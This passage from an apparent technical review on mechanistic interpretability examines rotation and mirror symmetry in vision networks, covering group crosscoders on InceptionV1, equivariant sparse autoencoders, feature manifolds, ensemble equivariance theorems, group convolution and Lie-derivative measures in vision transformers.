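An ordinary sparse autoencoder returns features in no particular order, so someone still has to notice that, for example, feature 12 is feature 700 rotated by 45 degrees. Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, automated this step by adapting the crosscoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that Lindsey and colleagues had recently introduced. A crosscoder reconstructs several lists of activations at once from one shared set of features. Lindsey and colleagues used lists from different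 layers or different models to find where the same feature recurs, while Gorton used lists from rotated and reflected versions of the same photograph.

She chose 16 rotations, in steps of 22.5 degrees, and the same 16 rotations of the mirror image. Together, these 32 transformations form what mathematicians call a dihedral group. For each photograph, she ran all 32 versions through InceptionV1 and recorded the activations in mixed3b at ten points, choosing points with large activations more often. She rotated the resulting grids of activations back before reading them, so that each point stayed on the same part of the picture. She also restricted the points to a circle, because the corners of a square picture leave the frame when it turns.

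The 32 lists for one point, placed end to end, form a single long vector x. With all 480 channels of mixed3b, it has 32 × 480 = 15,360 entries. The encoder receives only x₀, the 480 activations from the untransformed image, but the decoder has to reconstruct the whole vector:

f(x₀) = ReLU(Wₑx₀ + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f(x₀) + b_d

The loss has the same form as before, with the squared error over all 32 lists plus a sparsity penalty weighted by the length of each feature's direction. The encoder works on ordinary images, so Gorton could make feature visualisations in the usual way.

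Each feature's dictionary vector (its direction in the decoder) now has 32 blocks. The first block gives the activations that accompany the feature in the original image, the second gives those after the image is turned by 22.5 degrees, and so on. If two features are rotated copies of each other, their dictionary vectors should contain the same blocks in a different order.

For example, suppose a layer has four neurons, one each for curves that point up, right, down and left, and the group consists of the four quarter turns. The blocks of the up-curve feature are (up, right, down, left), and those of the right-curve feature are (right, down, left, up). No block matches the one in the same place in the other vector, so the two vectors look unrelated. Moving the first block of the up-curve vector to the end makes them identical.

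For a rotation, the method shifts the blocks around the circle in this way, separately for the original and mirrored halves. For a reflection, it swaps the two halves and reverses the order of all but the first block in the second half. The order reverses because a clockwise turn looks anticlockwise in a mirror. Both operations leave the contents of each block unchanged.

The similarity of features i and j is then the best match over all 32 transformations:

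Sᵢⱼ = max over g of cos(fᵢ, g·fⱼ)

The vectors fᵢ and fⱼ are dictionary vectors, and their cosine is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In the example with four quarter turns, the ordinary cosine between the up-curve and right-curve features is 0, but S is 1.

Gorton used these similarities to map the features with UMAP, which places similar items close together. The features formed distinct clusters that largely matched the families researchers had sorted by hand in 2020. Some clusters also had an internal order, such as the features for divots and corners, which ran from angular to curved. On a similar map of an ordinary sparse autoencoder for mixed3b, the curve detectors showed some structure among themselves, but the borders between families were less clear.

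Part of that difference may come from how she drew the maps. The map for the ordinary autoencoder used the plain cosine, so two rotated copies could look unrelated, while the group crosscoder's map used S, which was designed to bring copies together. A fairer comparison would also allow for rotation when measuring how similar the ordinary features are. Gorton describes a method for this, which she had worked on before crosscoders appeared. It records how strongly each feature responds to every transformed version of every image, then shifts those responses to find a match. The lists of responses become very long, and she gives no results for the method.

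Gorton also examined the symmetry of each feature on its own by comparing all 32 of its blocks with one another, which gives a 32 × 32 table of cosines. In the rotation part of the table, a curve detector's blocks matched only after a full turn of 360 degrees. The blocks of a line detector, feature 295, also matched after 180 degrees, or eight steps of 22.5 degrees, which produced extra diagonal stripes in its table.

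These signatures determine the size of a complete family, by the orbit-stabiliser theorem. Two of the 32 transformations leave a simple arc unchanged, so its family has 32/2 = 16 members. Four leave a straight line unchanged, so its family has 32/4 = 8. A researcher can use a feature's table to work out how large a family to look for, without deciding by eye whether the feature is a curve or a line.

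The evidence that the method works well is mostly visual. Gorton doesn't report the reconstruction error or sparsity, and she doesn't measure how well the clusters agree with the hand-made families or how many features belong to each. Without the reconstruction error, readers can't tell how much of the layer's activations the features explain, and features that explain only a small part could still form neat clusters. Gorton suggests extending the method to changes of scale and hue, but someone has to choose the symmetry group before training, so the method can't discover a kind of symmetry that nobody thought to include.

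The method also treats rotated copies as separate features, and only the comparison after training shows that they belong together. It describes only features, so extending it to circuits, by testing whether the weights between two automatically found families repeat, would require combining the dictionary with the network's kernels.

### Fitting a matrix to a transformation

There is an older way to look for symmetry that needs no list of features. Let ψ(x) be a layer's activations for image x, and g a transformation such as a quarter turn. A researcher can collect activations for many images before and after the turn and search for one matrix M that predicts the second set from the first:

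ψ(g·x) ≈ Mψ(x)

If the same M works for every image, the layer is equivariant, no matter how its features are distributed over neurons. Gorton traces this approach to Lenc and Vedaldi (2015), who studied linear maps between a network's representations of transformed images and found evidence of equivariance. In the toy layer with curves A, B and C, M is the 2 × 2 matrix that rotates the plane by 120 degrees. It would fit perfectly even though the neurons are not copies.

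If the neurons in a family are exact copies, M only has to move each activation from one neuron to the next, so every row and column has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. If the features are in superposition, M will usually have many non-zero entries. Gorton points out that evidence from a matrix like M doesn't show exactly what the network represents equivariantly, so she preferred a method that produces individual features.

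Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Group Equivariance Meets Mechanistic Interpretability*, combined a fitted matrix with a sparse autoencoder. They worked with the four rotations by multiples of 90 degrees and with synthetic images of 64 × 64 pixels that had one of eight shapes in each quadrant. They studied two small autoencoders, one convolutional and one fully connected, trained to compress and reconstruct these images. Each had a middle layer with 256 activations.

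They fitted a single matrix M for a quarter turn, requiring M² to predict the effect of a half turn and M³ the effect of a three-quarter turn. M started as the identity matrix, which predicts no change. After training, it explained on average 98.7% of the variation in the transformed activations. The identity matrix explained only 5% in the convolutional network and 49% in the fully connected one, so rotation changed the activations considerably and the fitted matrix captured most of the change.

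This is a strong result, but the images make it less surprising. Two of the eight shapes have two distinct orientations and six have four, which makes 28 combinations of shape and orientation. With four quadrants, 4 × 28 = 112 yes-or-no facts describe an image completely, and a quarter turn only changes their order. A layer with 256 activations can represent each fact with its own independent direction. If it does, an exact M must exist. Ordinary photographs can't be described by such a short list, and their features may have to share directions.

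The second component is an invariant sparse autoencoder. Its encoder E receives the activations for an image in any of the four rotations, and its decoder D must always reconstruct those for the original:

D(E(ψ(gᵖ·x))) ≈ ψ(x)

Multiplying the result by Mᵖ, where p is the number of quarter turns, restores the activations of the rotated image. Erdogan and Lucic chose this design because an ordinary autoencoder tends to learn a separate feature for every orientation, so its dictionary has to grow with the size of the group. They found that a one-layer encoder could fail to become invariant, so they added a second layer. They kept the decoder linear, so each reconstruction is still a sum of dictionary directions.

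To measure whether the features were useful, they trained simple classifiers on 180 yes-or-no questions about the images. Eight asked only whether a shape was present, 28 whether it was present in a particular orientation, 32 whether it was in a particular quadrant, and 112 specified both orientation and quadrant. They compared the equivariant autoencoder, which had 2,048 features, with an ordinary one of the same size and a wide one with four times as many features, enough for a separate copy of each feature in every rotation.

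The equivariant autoencoder's features gave the best results on the questions that ignored orientation and position, and in some settings these results were as good as those from all 256 original activations. Its features did worse on the other questions, as expected, because training had removed the information about rotation. When the classifiers used the reconstructed activations instead, the equivariant version beat both the ordinary and the wide autoencoder on every group of questions. An ordinary autoencoder with a two-layer encoder matched the equivariant version only when each input could activate 32 features, the least sparse setting. Some of the advantage may therefore come from the more powerful encoder.

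The comparison is also uneven, because someone has to supply p, the amount by which the image has turned, to apply Mᵖ, while the other autoencoders must store that information in their features. Researchers know p when they rotate the images themselves, but a photograph from a dataset doesn't come with a value of p. A single photograph can also contain curves at many angles, and the method merges rotated versions of the whole image, not the differently oriented curves inside it.

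The equivariant autoencoder's invariance came with weaker reconstruction overall. It matched the wide autoencoder when few features could be active, but the ordinary autoencoders generally balanced accuracy and sparsity better. Erdogan and Lucic call their results early and list the synthetic task, small networks and small group as limitations. They also did not require M⁴ to be the identity matrix, although four quarter turns leave any image unchanged.

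### Ten detectors or one continuous feature

A curve can have any orientation, so no particular number of curve detectors makes a complete set. Gorton's results could mean that mixed3b has more than ten curve features, or that it has a single continuously varying feature, of which ten neurons and a larger number of autoencoder features are samples. As a drawn curve turns through 360 degrees, the layer's activations change gradually and return to where they started, tracing a closed loop. This loop is a feature manifold, a curve or surface in activation space along which a feature varies.

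Splitting a loop into more pieces lowers a sparse autoencoder's error. Suppose the loop is a circle, so that a curve at orientation θ produces the activations (cos θ, sin θ), and the autoencoder may use only one feature at a time. With ten evenly spaced directions, the nearest one is at most 18 degrees away, and the average squared error is about 3.2% of the squared length of the activations. With twenty directions, the error falls to about 0.8%, and it keeps falling as more are added. The number of curve detectors the autoencoder finds therefore depends partly on the dictionary size the researcher chose, and counting them doesn't reveal how many the network has. The layer does distinguish the orientations of the new detectors that fill the gaps, but these detectors need not be separate features that were left without neurons during training.

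Goodfire, an interpretability company, compares an autoencoder's features to the blind men in the story who each touch one part of an elephant. No single feature covers a whole curved manifold, but a group of features can reconstruct it. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studies when and how this happens.

*Structuring Sparsity* changes the penalty instead. Its dictionary consists of blocks of directions, and training minimises

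½‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (number of active blocks)

Each active block adds a penalty of λ, regardless of the values inside it, which can be negative because there is no ReLU. An ordinary autoencoder penalizes each direction separately, while a block of two directions can represent every point on a circle exactly, with the same penalty at every angle. In practice, the researchers fix the number of active blocks and keep those with the largest activations. In tests on artificial data made by adding up circles, spheres and similar shapes, single blocks recovered 93% to 97% of the variation in each shape, while an ordinary sparse autoencoder recovered about 53%. Because these data exactly match the method's assumption, the tests show that it can find such shapes but don't show whether real layers contain them.

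For InceptionV1's curves, the researchers allowed 16 directions per block. In the block that covers all orientations, the pairs of waves cos(ωθ) and sin(ωθ) with ω = 1, 2 and 3 accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variation in how the block responds to orientation. Each pair needs two directions, so six directions account for 89% of the variation.

Any response to a turning curve can be written as a sum of enough such waves, so the researchers checked whether noise could explain the second and third waves. They kept the first wave, replaced everything else with random noise of the same total size, and sent the result through the same block. The second and third waves then each accounted for only about 0.04% of the variation.

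This rules out noise, but not a simpler source of the extra waves. If every neuron responded to an angle δ from its preferred orientation with ReLU(cos δ), a smooth bump that covers half the circle, the ReLU alone would put about 15% of the variation into the second wave and leave 84% in the first. A narrower bump would spread more of the variation over the higher waves. The real curve detectors have fairly narrow bumps, so a ring of ordinary detectors would produce higher waves without any additional features. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun describe the waves as symmetries that the model has learned, but the waves could equally result from how sharply each detector is tuned.

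The two descriptions are therefore compatible. Ten overlapping bumps already make a continuous loop, because the activations change smoothly from one detector to the next. Calling this one feature or ten makes little difference to what the layer represents, but it does change the compressed description, because a manifold replaces the list of detectors with a formula for every angle:

m(θ) = Σ_ω r_ω (cos(ωθ) · u_ω + sin(ωθ) · v_ω)

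Here m(θ) is the curve feature's contribution to the activations after subtracting its average, u_ω and v_ω are two directions in the layer, and r_ω is the strength of the wave. Rotating the picture by an angle α rotates the activations by ωα in the plane of each wave. This gives the matrix M for every rotation, including rotations by angles that fall between neurons.

The weights between two curve families could become simpler too. Leaving position aside, ten input and ten output detectors have 100 weights, which exact rotation and mirror symmetry reduce to six. A smooth function made of a constant and three waves needs four coefficients and also gives the weights for orientations in between. That is only two fewer than six, and leaving out the higher waves introduces some error. The manifold mainly helps explain the irregular cases, since a neuron at an odd angle, or one that responds to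 two angles, can be a different sample of the same smooth function instead of an exception.

Nobody has yet shown that InceptionV1's weights take this form. *Structuring Sparsity* analyses activations, and measured description length in DINOv3, a vision transformer, rather than for the curve circuit. It tested whether movement within a block changes a network's behaviour in the image generator SDXL, where moving around a block for pretzels changed the shape of the generated pretzel. The corresponding experiment in InceptionV1 would move the activations along the curve loop and check whether the circle and spiral detectors in later layers respond as if the curve in the picture had turned.

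## Why the copies form, and networks that build them in

Something about InceptionV1's training must favour rotated curve detectors, because its architecture does not require them. One plausible cause is the symmetry of natural images. Edges and curves occur in photographs at every angle, so a network that uses them needs detectors for every angle. Whole objects usually appear upright. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) points out that ImageNet contains very few upside-down dogs or vehicles. But dogs face left about as often as right. These patterns would explain why InceptionV1 has rotated families in its early layers and mainly mirrored pairs in the middle ones.

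Data augmentation could add to the effect. Researchers often add transformed copies of images to a training set, and *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries* (Bökman and Kahl, 2023) states that image classifiers in practice always train on horizontally flipped copies. Flips could strengthen mirrored pairs, but they can't explain curve detectors at ten angles.

The number of neurons might matter too, though the direction is less obvious. A small network has to represent images efficiently, which might favour regular families, but a family also takes up channels. Bökman and Kahl describe a case in which an important feature appears in several orientations in every image. Detecting it in one orientation is then enough to give the right answer on all the data, so a small network would do better to use its other neurons for something else.

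### Varying the causes one at a time

Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, tested these causes with a score that needs no hand-sorted families. For a channel c and a transformation g, it is

E(c, g) = max over c′ of corr( f(g·x)_c , g·f(x)_c′ )

The first map is channel c's response to the transformed image. The second is channel c′'s response to the original image, with the transformation applied to that response. If c′ is a rotated copy of c, the two maps match and their correlation is 1. To measure invariance, the researchers compare channel c only with itself. They chose correlation over the more common cosine similarity because the cosine rises with a layer's average activation, which makes layers hard to compare.

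To test the effect of the data, they trained a seven-layer convolutional network, with 20 channels per layer, on handwritten digits. They left out 0, 1, 6 and 8, which can resemble a digit when rotated. The first version of the task used upright digits. The second rotated each digit by a random multiple of 90 degrees and kept its label. The third used the same rotations, but the network had to identify both the digit and its rotation, which makes 24 classes.

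The three versions differed only near the output, and produced about the same rotation equivariance in the early and middle layers. In those layers, equivariance was also much higher than invariance, so the networks had more rotated copies of features, in different channels, than features that ignore rotation. Rotated copies therefore don't depend on rotated training images, presumably because upright digits already contain strokes at many angles. The size of the gap between equivariance and invariance is less certain, because taking the best match among 20 channels raises the equivariance score even where no copies exist, and Bruintjes and colleagues give no score for an untrained network.

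Their experiments on augmentation and network size measured equivariance to translation rather than rotation. They trained ResNet-44 on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, and shifted test images diagonally by one to 16 pixels. Random crops, which move the object around the frame, increased equivariance from the middle layers onward. So did RandAugment, which applies a random choice of image changes. Horizontal flips had no clear effect, and CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, lowered equivariance in the middle layers. An earlier version of the work, Motyka (2022), *Learned Equivariance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, had listed CutMix among the methods that raise equivariance, so the CutMix result is not stable.

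To test the effect of network size, the researchers multiplied the channels of a 40-layer network by 1, 2, 4 and 8. The wider networks had less translation equivariance in their intermediate layers, although all four ended up about equally invariant. The score uses the best match among a network's channels, which favors wider networks, so their lower scores are more convincing. But this result only covers translation, where convolution already supplies most of the symmetry, and the researchers found no sign of copies in separate channels. These experiments did not test whether a shortage of neurons also produces rotated families.

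The evidence about convolution comes from six networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet. The four convolutional networks had more translation and rotation equivariance in their early and middle layers than the other two, a vision transformer and MLP-Mixer, which cuts the image into patches as the transformer does but uses neither convolution nor attention. The six networks differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of convolution. The more accurate networks tended to have more translation equivariance, while rotation equivariance in the intermediate layers had little relation to accuracy. Six networks are too few to settle either point.

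Kvinge and colleagues trained ordinary convolutional networks on randomly rotated digits until accuracy exceeded 98%. The final layers became more invariant during training, but the channels in the earlier layers did not become more equivariant. The main measure compared each channel only with itself. A perfect family of eight rotated edge detectors would score badly on it, because rotating the image moves the response to another channel. The experiment is therefore evidence against symmetric single channels, but not against the idea that training produces equivariant layers, and it is compatible with what Bruintjes and colleagues found.

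Bökman and Kahl looked for copies in other channels. They trained VGG11, a plain convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and searched for the reordering of each layer's channels that best matched the mirrored kernels to the originals. They trained one network with a penalty for changing its output when an image was flipped. Nearly all of its 64 first-layer filters were either mirror-symmetric or had a mirrored twin. A second network, trained with flipped images but without the penalty, had the same structure, but its twins matched less closely.

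They conjecture that ordinary training on symmetric data usually ends near a network built from exact copies. If a network consisted only of exact mirrored pairs and symmetric filters, mirroring all its kernels would give the same network with its channels reordered. Once the channels were put back in order, averaging the two sets of weights would change nothing. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, averaging a network with its own mirror image hurt performance less than averaging two separately trained networks. This supports the conjecture for reflections, the only symmetry they tested.

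### A symmetric loss can have lopsided solutions

Symmetric data make the loss symmetric. If each image and its mirror image are equally likely and have the same label, mirroring a network's weights doesn't change its average error. But the weights with the lowest error need not be symmetric, so symmetric data don't guarantee a symmetric network.

A network with a single weight shows the problem. Let f(x) = w·x, and let the transformation change x to −x. It has the same effect as changing w to −w, so only w = 0 gives an invariant network. Suppose the loss is

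L(w) = (w² − 1)²

This loss is the same for w and −w, and it is lowest at w = 1 and w = −1. Training ends at 1 if the random starting weight is positive and at −1 if it is negative. Neither result is invariant, but the average of the two outputs is, because it is zero for every x.

The same reasoning applies to large networks. If the starting weights are mirrored, each training step is mirrored too, and so are the final weights. If every set of random starting weights is as likely as its mirrored version, the same is true of every trained network, and the average output over all trained networks is equivariant.

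Gerken and Kessel (2024), in *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, proved a result of this kind for infinitely wide networks. An ensemble averages the predictions of networks trained from different random weights. In the limit of infinite width, this average is a weighted sum of the training labels, with coefficients that depend on a fixed measure of similarity between images, called the neural tangent kernel (unrelated to convolution kernels). Rotating two images by the same angle doesn't change their similarity. If the training set contains every rotation of every image, rotating a test image therefore only reorders its similarities to the training images. If rotating an image also doesn't change its label, the average prediction stays the same.

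The theorem assumes a finite group and training on every transformed copy. It holds at every stage of training and for every input, including images unlike any in the training data.

Gerken and Kessel also tested finite networks. In one experiment, fully connected networks learned the energy of a 5×5 grid of magnetic spins, which stays the same when the grid is rotated by a quarter turn. On inputs unlike the training data, the average prediction of a large ensemble varied across the four rotations by about 0.8% of a typical energy, compared with 82% for individual networks. In another experiment, they trained networks on pictures of clothing at 16 rotations and tested them on handwritten digits. On average, an ensemble of 100 networks gave the same answer as for the unrotated digit at 15.2 of the 16 rotations, while single networks did so at 12.8.

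*Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) extends the result from infinitely wide networks to finite ones, with ordinary stochastic training and randomly chosen transformations. The proof requires random starting weights with no preferred orientation, and an architecture in which transforming any allowed weights gives weights that are also allowed. A square kernel window meets the second condition for quarter turns. Adding an extra cell on one side breaks it, because a quarter turn moves that cell to a place where the architecture allows no weight.

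These theorems don't explain the families in InceptionV1, which is a single network, not an average over many. *Equivariant Neural Tangent Kernels* (2024) notes that most individual networks trained with augmentation will not be equivariant, even when their average is. The ensemble is also equivariant before training, when its members have random weights and no curve detectors. So the average's equivariance can't be what makes copies appear in individual networks.

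The guarantees are weaker for a single network. *Optimization Dynamics of Equivariant and Augmented Neural Networks* (2023) shows that, under suitable conditions, a network whose layers start out exactly equivariant stays that way under idealised training on augmented data. In the one-weight example, a weight that starts at w = 0 stays there because the slope of the loss is zero at that point. But 0 is a peak of the loss, so even a tiny disturbance sends the weight towards 1 or −1. The paper finds that solutions with equivariant layers are more often stable when the architecture enforces the symmetry than when augmentation only encourages it.

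### From a symmetric network to symmetric layers

A network can also be symmetric as a whole without obvious symmetry in its parts. Bökman and Kahl give a tiny example:

f(x₁, x₂) = 0 · ReLU(x₁)

The output is always zero, so swapping the inputs doesn't change it. But the hidden neuron depends only on x₁, and x₂ has no matching neuron. Setting the neuron's incoming weight to zero removes this exception, because the function stays the same and both layers become equivariant.

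The layerwise theorem by Shahverdi and colleagues applies to deep networks. With identifiable weights, as explained earlier, reordering and rescaling hidden neurons are essentially the only changes that preserve the function. For several common architectures, almost all choices of weights meet this condition. But inactive or duplicated neurons break it, and the particular weights that make a network equivariant may include some. The theorem therefore asks only for weak identifiability: the weights θ must come from a smaller network with identifiable weights, by the addition of inactive or redundant neurons. If θ is weakly identifiable and

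f(g·x; θ) = g·f(x; θ) for every g and x

then each hidden layer has a transformation for every g that makes all the layers equivariant. Some weights, like the one in Bökman and Kahl's example, are not even weakly identifiable. Shahverdi and colleagues conjecture that one can always replace them with weights that are, without changing the function. Mathematicians have proved this for some activation functions, including tanh. In those cases, every equivariant network has an equivalent choice of weights that is equivariant layer by layer.

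An ordinary trained network falls outside the theorem for several reasons. Its symmetry is approximate, while the theorem needs exact equality for every possible input. A small departure from equality can leave a neuron with no partner at all:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) + ε · ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂)

For small ε and inputs of moderate size, swapping x₁ and x₂ barely changes the output. But the network has no neuron that computes ReLU(x₂ − 2x₁), which would be the third neuron's copy. A trained network could contain thousands of neurons like the third, each with a small effect on the output. A theorem that covers such a network would have to show that nearly symmetric behaviour implies nearly symmetric weights, with a bound on how far the weights can deviate from symmetry.

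Deep ReLU networks also lack a general proof of identifiability. One obstacle is the identity ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t, which allows a pair of neurons to pass a signal through a layer as if the ReLU were absent. Such a signal can transform in ways other than a reordering of neurons. The theorem doesn't cover skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, as in ResNets. The starting assumption is also doubtful for rotation in InceptionV1, because training on few upside-down dogs puts little pressure on a network to classify them correctly, so the theorem fits the mirrored pairs better than the rotated curves.

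Shahverdi and colleagues trained small fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 with a penalty for violating mirror symmetry. With tanh after the first layer, the 64 first-layer filters were mostly mirror-symmetric or had a mirrored copy, sometimes with its signs reversed, as predicted. With GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that satisfies the same identity, many filters instead had a copy with reversed signs and no mirroring, which is the predicted loophole. This was most pronounced in a network trained to reproduce its input, which benefits from letting signals pass unchanged.

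### Group convolution

The uncertainty disappears if the architecture makes the copies. Ordinary convolution applies one kernel at every position. Cohen and Welling generalised it to group convolution, which also applies the kernel in every orientation. For quarter turns, let R be a turn by 90 degrees and let r = 0, 1, 2, 3 count the turns. The first layer computes four maps from one learned kernel K:

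h_r(p) = Σᵤ K(R⁻ʳu) · x(p + u)

If K detects a vertical edge that is dark on the left, each of the four maps shows edges with a different dark side: left, right, top or bottom.

The next layer receives four oriented maps and must again produce four. It learns four kernels, K₀ to K₃, where the subscript is the number of quarter turns from the output's orientation to the input's:

h′_r(p) = Σₛ Σᵤ Kₛ₋ᵣ(R⁻ʳu) · hₛ(p + u)

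The subscript s − r wraps around, so −1 means 3. The network fills all 16 connections from the four learned kernels:

| Output orientation | Input 0° | Input 90° | Input 180° | Input 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | K₀ | K₁ | K₂ | K₃ |
| 90° | K₃, turned 90° | K₀, turned 90° | K₁, turned 90° | K₂, turned 90° |
| 180° | K₂, turned 180° | K₃, turned 180° | K₀, turned 180° | K₁, turned 180° |
| 270° | K₁, turned 270° | K₂, turned 270° | K₃, turned 270° | K₀, turned 270° |

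This is the weight rule for equivariant circuits, imposed exactly instead of learned approximately. All four orientations must also share one bias. As with the four curve detectors, the layer needs only a quarter of the weights, but it still has to calculate with all 16 kernels. Taking the largest of the four outputs at the end gives a feature that doesn't depend on orientation.

Cohen and Welling reported an error of 2.28% on rotated handwritten digits, the best published result at the time. They also found that replacing ordinary convolutions with group convolutions consistently improved accuracy without further tuning.

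Finer rotations are harder because they don't map the pixel grid onto itself. *Learning Steerable Filters for Rotation Equivariant CNNs* (2017) warns that interpolation errors can be severe in kernels of the usual small size. The paper builds each kernel from smooth patterns that a formula can rotate to any angle. Designed symmetry is still imperfect in practice. In Gerken and Kessel's test with 16 rotations, a network of this type gave the same answer at 15.1 of them on average, about the same as the ensemble of 100 ordinary networks.

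### Sixteen forced copies

Olah and colleagues used an equivariant network to check their account of InceptionV1. They trained a model loosely based on InceptionV1 using ImageNet, forcing half of the neurons into families of 16 rotated copies and making the other half invariant to rotation. If the families they had sorted by hand were real, the tied neurons should learn similar templates. In the layer corresponding to mixed3b, they found analogues of InceptionV1's curve, boundary and fur detectors, and of its divot detectors, which respond to sharp bumps in an outline. They call this a successful and fairly non-trivial prediction of interpretability.

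The architecture makes 16 copies of any template, so the copies themselves are not evidence. The templates, however, are learned, and the network learned ones for curves and parted fur. This suggests that these are useful units for recognising photographs, and that rotated copies of one template can replace InceptionV1's slightly irregular detectors.

The success is modest, though, because curve detectors had already turned up in several other networks and might have been expected in one more. The fur and divot detectors are more specific and therefore better evidence. The researchers matched the features by eye and don't report how many of InceptionV1's families had no counterpart. In a stricter test, they would publish the list of expected families before training and have someone unfamiliar with it sort the new features.

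The model's test accuracy was also "abysmal", which Olah and colleagues attribute to a lack of tuning. They don't give a figure or compare the model with an equally untuned one without the forced copies, so the constraint may also have lowered the accuracy. The features still match, but a network that classifies well under the same constraint might learn different ones.

### Easier to read, at a price

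In a network with built-in symmetry, the architecture specifies the members of each family, so researchers don't have to search for them as they do in InceptionV1. They also don't have to check the copies for small differences. Olah and colleagues hope that the right architecture could make early vision ten times simpler to understand, so that understanding it goes from "possible with effort" to "easily achievable".

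A saving that large requires nearly every neuron to belong to a family. If a share q of the channels come in families of 16, the number of different templates per channel is

(1 − q) + q/16

With q = 0.5 this is 0.53, so the reader has a little over half as much to study. Reducing it to 0.1 requires q = 0.96, which is conceivable in early vision but not in later layers. Olah and colleagues say that the vast majority of features in early vision vary by rotation, hue, scale or a combination of these. Weight tying also doesn't make a template itself clearer. If one detector responds to both curves and fur, the architecture produces 16 detectors that respond to both.

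The drawbacks of building in symmetry depend on how symmetric the task is. A classifier that ignores rotation cannot distinguish a 6 from a 9. Equivariant layers avoid this problem as long as the network keeps track of orientation until the end, but they still use channels for versions of a feature that may never occur. A detector for upright dog heads needs perhaps two copies, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, so most of a family of 16 rotated copies would go unused.

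Results on CIFAR-10, whose objects are mostly upright, are mixed. Cohen and Welling improved accuracy there, and *Deep Rotation Equivariant Network* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2017) reports gains with the same number of parameters. But *Co-Attentive Equivariant Neural Networks* (2019) cites a finding that too many rotation-equivariant layers lowered performance on the same dataset. Both results make sense if small patterns are more symmetric than whole objects. Olah and colleagues suggest choosing each layer's symmetry based on the families that form naturally. For InceptionV1, that would mean tying rotations and hues in early vision, and only mirror images from the middle layers on.

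## Symmetry in vision transformers

A designer can build rotated kernels into a convolutional network, but a standard vision transformer has hardly any kernels to rotate. It cuts the image into square patches, often 16×16 pixels, and multiplies the pixels of each patch by the same matrix to produce a token. *Vanilla Group Equivariant Vision Transformer* (Fu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes this step as a convolution whose kernel size and step size both equal the patch size. With 16×16 patches, a 224×224 image becomes 14 × 14 = 196 tokens. All of them pass through the same weights, so the architecture uses each weight 196 times.

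### Shuffled patches and shifted pictures

Without positional encoding, the network is equivariant to all 196! reorderings of the patches. A few of these reorderings are shifts, such as moving the picture by one patch with the last column wrapping around to the front. But a shift of one pixel changes the contents of every patch, and no reordering can undo that. A convolution with stride 1 is equivariant to the same one-pixel shift, except at the edges.

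In another way, the symmetry under reordering is too large. A convolutional kernel can respond specifically to wheels below windows, but a transformer classifier without positional encoding would give the same output for an image of a car whether or not its patches were shuffled.

Positional encodings bring the arrangement back. The original vision transformer adds a learned vector pᵢ to each token xᵢ, so the attention score between tokens i and j, leaving out the division by √d, is

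(xᵢ + pᵢ) B (xⱼ + pⱼ)ᵀ, with B = W_Q W_Kᵀ

The 196 position vectors are free parameters. Nothing in the architecture keeps the score the same when both patches move one place to the right, so the network has to learn this from data. The Swin transformer, which restricts attention to local windows, instead adds a learned number that depends only on the displacement between the two patches:

xᵢ B xⱼᵀ + b(j − i)

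This ties weights as a convolution does, since every pair of patches with the same displacement shares one value of b. But the values for "one patch to the right" and "one patch up" are separate parameters. Neither kind of encoding builds in rotation or reflection, so any rotated family in such a network must come from training.

### The Lie derivative

One way to find out what training adds is to measure how a network's output changes when its input moves. In *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) measure how fast equivariance fails at the very start of a transformation. This detects errors that appear at half-pixel shifts, which whole-pixel shifts miss, and avoids having to choose how large a transformation to test.

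Let T_t be a transformation of size t, such as a rotation by the angle t. Transform the image, run the network f, and undo the transformation at the output:

F_t(x) = T_t⁻¹ f(T_t x)

If f is equivariant, F_t(x) equals f(x) for every t. The Lie derivative is the rate at which F_t(x) changes at t = 0:

Lf(x) = dF_t(x)/dt at t = 0

A classifier outputs a list of class scores, which should not change when the input is transformed, so there is nothing to undo. For example, suppose the input is a point (x, y) and the output is x² + cy². As the point rotates about the origin, x changes at the rate −y and y at the rate x, so the output changes at the rate 2(c − 1)xy. This is zero for every point only if c = 1, when the output is the squared distance from the origin.

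To summarise a network in one number, Gruver and colleagues average the squared length of the Lie derivative over many images and divide by the number of outputs. They call this the local equivariance error. It also splits up by layer. If h is the first part of a network and f the rest, then

L(f∘h)(x) = (Lf)(h(x)) + df · (Lh)(x)

where df is the matrix of f's derivatives at h(x). The first term is the error that the later layers introduce. The second is the error from the earlier layers, which the later ones can amplify or reduce.

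The Lie derivative can show that a network's answers are stable under rotation, but not whether the network achieves this with rotated copies of a detector. In their published code for rotation, Gruver and colleagues rotate a grid of activations back but leave its channels in place. Like the main measure that Kvinge and colleagues used, this procedure counts even a perfect family of rotated detectors as an error.

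### Transformers and convolutional networks compared

Gruver and colleagues measured equivariance in 410 trained image classifiers, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and MLP-Mixers. More accurate networks had lower translation error. Among networks of equal accuracy, convolutional ones were not significantly more equivariant than the others, although their architecture is designed for translation. The results for rotation and shearing were similar.

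Bruintjes and colleagues found more equivariance in the early and middle layers of four convolutional networks than in a transformer and a Mixer. This can be consistent with Gruver and colleagues' result, because they mainly compared final class scores. A transformer's answers can be as stable as a convolutional network's even if its intermediate features are less equivariant.

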